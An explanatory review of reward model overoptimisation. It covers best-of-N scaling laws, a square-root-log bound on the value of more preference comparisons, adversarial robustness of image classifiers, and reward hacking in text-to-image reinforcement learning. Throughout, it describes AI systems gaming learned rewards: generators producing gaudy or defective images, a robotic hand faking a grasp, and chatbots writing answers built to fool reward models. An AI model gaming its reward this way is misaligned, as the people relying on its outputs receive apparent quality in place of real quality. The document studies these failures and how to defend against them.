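Researchers call this way of searching best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. To measure how far the search has moved the system from its original behaviour, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K. For each answer the system now gives, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then average over the answers. For best-of-N selection,

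K = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

so K is 0 for a single answer, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.0 for N = 8,192. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to score highly can also set a limit on K, known as the divergence budget.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of what such a search does to true quality. They could ask the large reward model that supplied their labels for the true score of every answer that the search picked. With d = √K, the gain in true reward under best-of-N selection followed

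R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the learned reward model. True reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large, the whole gain has gone. The learned score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

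Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation across all these approaches.

Random errors in the learned score need not cause a fall in true quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be two points better than average. Searching harder for high-scoring answers still improves expected quality, but only by half as much as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer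 answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping.

### The square-root-log law

More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start with an idealised problem in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and each answer has a probability p of being a suitable reply to the next question. However the system uses the comparisons, its average gain in true quality is at most

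σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The K in this bound limits how much a system can search. A system with divergence budget K can do roughly as well as one that picks the best of e^K random answers. The best of n normal draws is on average at most σ·√(2·ln n) above the mean, so setting n = e^K gives σ·√(2K). Gao and colleagues measured this square-root rise before the peak.

The other term reflects the limit on data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the new question. In the idealised problem, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so even a perfect ranking of the labelled answers only lets the system choose the best of about 2pM. If Z is the amount by which that answer beats the average, then for any positive t the mean of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). It follows that the mean of Z is at most

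ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the value of t that makes this smallest gives σ·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm and the square root together make extra comparisons worth very little. The table shows the data-limited bound for two values of p.

| Comparisons | Bound if p = 1 | Bound if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 1.97σ |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 3.58σ |

With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by only about 24%, and doubling the bound would take about 650 trillion comparisons. Extra labels raise the bound more if labels carry over less well from one question to another. With p = 0.001, the same hundredfold increase raises it by 81%.

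To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge. A chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which made 300 pairs per question. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each model picked the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new questions, and the judge scored its choices. For each training-set size, the researchers recorded the highest true reward reached with any number of candidate answers.

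The proposed formula, a + b·√(ln M), explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak reward when the labels contained no noise, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers randomly reversed a third of them. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to √M explained only 80%. But growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well as the proposed formula, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

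It is also weak evidence for the mechanism in the proof. The test answers were all new, so the labels would have been useless in the idealised problem. The reward models succeeded because they generalised from labelled answers to similar ones, which the theory represents only through p. Each question supplied 300 pairs, so adding comparisons also meant adding questions, and some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety.

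Even the noisy labels differed only randomly from one model's scores, so the experiment left out both human disagreement and the mistakes that people share. Gao and colleagues give an example of a shared mistake, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

The derivation does not depend on the comparisons being about values. If people judged which pictures looked more like a dog, the same bound would apply to a search for the most doglike picture.

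### Adversarial images

Research on whether learned perceptual categories withstand optimisation has mostly used adversarial images. An attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and searches for a tiny change to its pixels that produces a wrong label. The altered photograph usually looks the same to a person. The standard defence, adversarial training, searches for such changes during training and teaches the classifier to give the altered images their original labels.

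Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that resisting adversarial attacks can take far more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy does. In their simplest case, an image is a list of d numbers, and the average images of the two classes are opposites, with a lot of random variation around each. One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error below 1%. But if an attacker can change every number by up to ε, the learner needs about ε²·√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, whatever the training method. For the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

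One simple learner uses its single example as a set of weights, each of which contains a random error. On an ordinary image, these errors mostly cancel out. An attacker can shift every number in the image in the direction that its weight makes most harmful, so thousands of small errors add up. Averaging more examples makes the errors smaller.

How many extra examples are needed depends on the data and the learner. In a second case, where every number is either 1 or −1, the learner can round altered numbers back to the originals, and one example is enough again. In both cases the labels are perfect and involve no value judgments, so disagreement about labels can't explain why the attacked problem is harder.

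The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained classified about 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the most robust models on a public leaderboard with the best ordinary classifiers.

| Dataset | Most robust model, attacked images | Same model, ordinary images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
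| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The attacks on ImageNet are allowed to change each pixel only half as much as those on the other two datasets. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. Still, perceptual categories that classifiers otherwise learn almost perfectly remain easy to attack.

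Learning to resist attacks has also required a very large amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images by training on 500 million samples, most of them artificial, although the dataset has only 50,000 training images. They predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. People would also get only about 90% right, because some attacks change what a picture shows. Of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network, the researchers judged 727 to be no longer valid pictures of the original object. Without those, they put the network at 79.5% and people at 96.5%, though only three people took part, all of them members of the research team.

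Adding pretraining images also improves robustness only slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on visibly distorted pictures, such as photographs overlaid with coloured shapes. The share of distortions that fooled a model fell by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size, though these effects overlap because larger models also tended to have more data. The diminishing returns resemble those for reward models, but most of these distortions were fixed in advance, so the study tests how models handle unfamiliar pictures more than how they withstand a search for a particular model's errors.

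Adversarial training does not make a classifier draw its boundaries where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that one adversarially trained classifier confidently put in one class and another put in a different class, such as golden retriever and lion. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 49% to 51% of the time on pictures from the searches it was used in, while other people's majority answer matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

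The two classifiers in each search always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer, and their average has to be 50%. Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers that took no part in the search provide a fairer test. They matched people's answers 67% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. People therefore share a boundary for "golden retriever" that these classifiers have not fully learned, and a search finds the places where the classifiers' boundary differs from people's.

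### One image generator, two kinds of reward

The most direct comparison of evaluative and perceptual rewards is in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Hong, Kao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of one image generator against different scores. One score, HPS, came from a model trained on people's preferences between images. Another came from an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the picture.

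Each copy of the generator improved on the score it was trained on and got worse on the other kind of score. The copy trained on preferences produced gaudy, oversaturated pictures that matched the request less well. The copy trained on the detector produced simple scenes with the objects in the middle, and its scores for appearance fell. Both produced distortions, such as impossible tennis rackets and people with extra limbs.

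Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect. HPS, the preference score, did little better than guessing. It was higher for the clean image in 108 pairs and for the defective one in 94. The detector mostly missed the defects. It gave equal scores in 143 pairs, scored the clean image higher in 46 and scored the defective one higher in 13. Either weakness lets a generator raise its score while still producing visible defects.

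The preference score may have failed sooner. Hong and colleagues planned about 3,000 training steps, but the measurements for the generator trained on preferences began to collapse soon after step 1,200. This is weak evidence, because the two scores may change the generator by different amounts at each step, and they came from different models trained on different data.

Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to write better instructions for a model that spots defects, and added its verdict to the reward. This helped both generators about equally. On a separate benchmark, the realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for the generator trained on preferences and from 0.41 to 0.56 for the one trained on the detector. The original generator had scored 0.36, so by this measure both kinds of training had already improved realism before this change.

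A cleaner experiment would show people pairs of pictures and ask which picture in each pair looks more like a dog and which is more attractive. Two scoring models, one for each question, would be trained on equal numbers of answers, and each would pick the picture it scores highest from N new ones. New raters would then judge the chosen pictures, to test whether attractiveness peaks at a much smaller N than likeness to a dog. Both searches should use best-of-N selection, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain, so equal divergence would not mean equally hard searches if the methods differed.

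### What systems are asked to maximise

Present evidence suggests that learned boundaries in general are vulnerable to search, not just those for values. Evaluative concepts may still be more affected in practice, because developers ask systems to maximise them. Most image classifiers sort photographs that nobody chose in order to fool them, whereas a reward model is usually the target of a search, and the developer's own training procedure can exploit its errors from the first step.

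A search for a perceptual category also has a natural stopping point. Once a picture clearly shows a dog, a more doglike one is rarely useful, and hardly anybody needs the maximally facelike image from the argument about faces. But a better answer is nearly always useful, so developers have a reason to keep searching until true quality stops rising.

Labels aimed at the weak points can help much more than extra ordinary ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a chatbot to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. More than 80% of these attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, one of them an earlier model in the same series as the judge that Aouad and colleagues treated as the truth. Some of the winning answers had no punctuation, or random text in the middle. (The adversarial tests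 on which Wang and colleagues' reward models kept improving used planted errors, which are probably easier to resist than errors found by searching against the model.)

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answers as better, and added the pairs to the training data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Developers could train a chatbot against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before overoptimisation set in. By the square-root-log bound with p = 1, going from 10,000 ordinary comparisons to 11,000 would add only about half a percent. That bound assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing their quality, so it does not apply to pairs chosen to correct known failures.

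This remedy is much like adversarial training for images, but good corrective labels may be harder to get for values. People largely agreed about the strange pictures that Reznik and colleagues found, so a developer could label them reliably. But a search against a reward model may move on from random text to confident, well-written answers with a false step that takes an hour to check.
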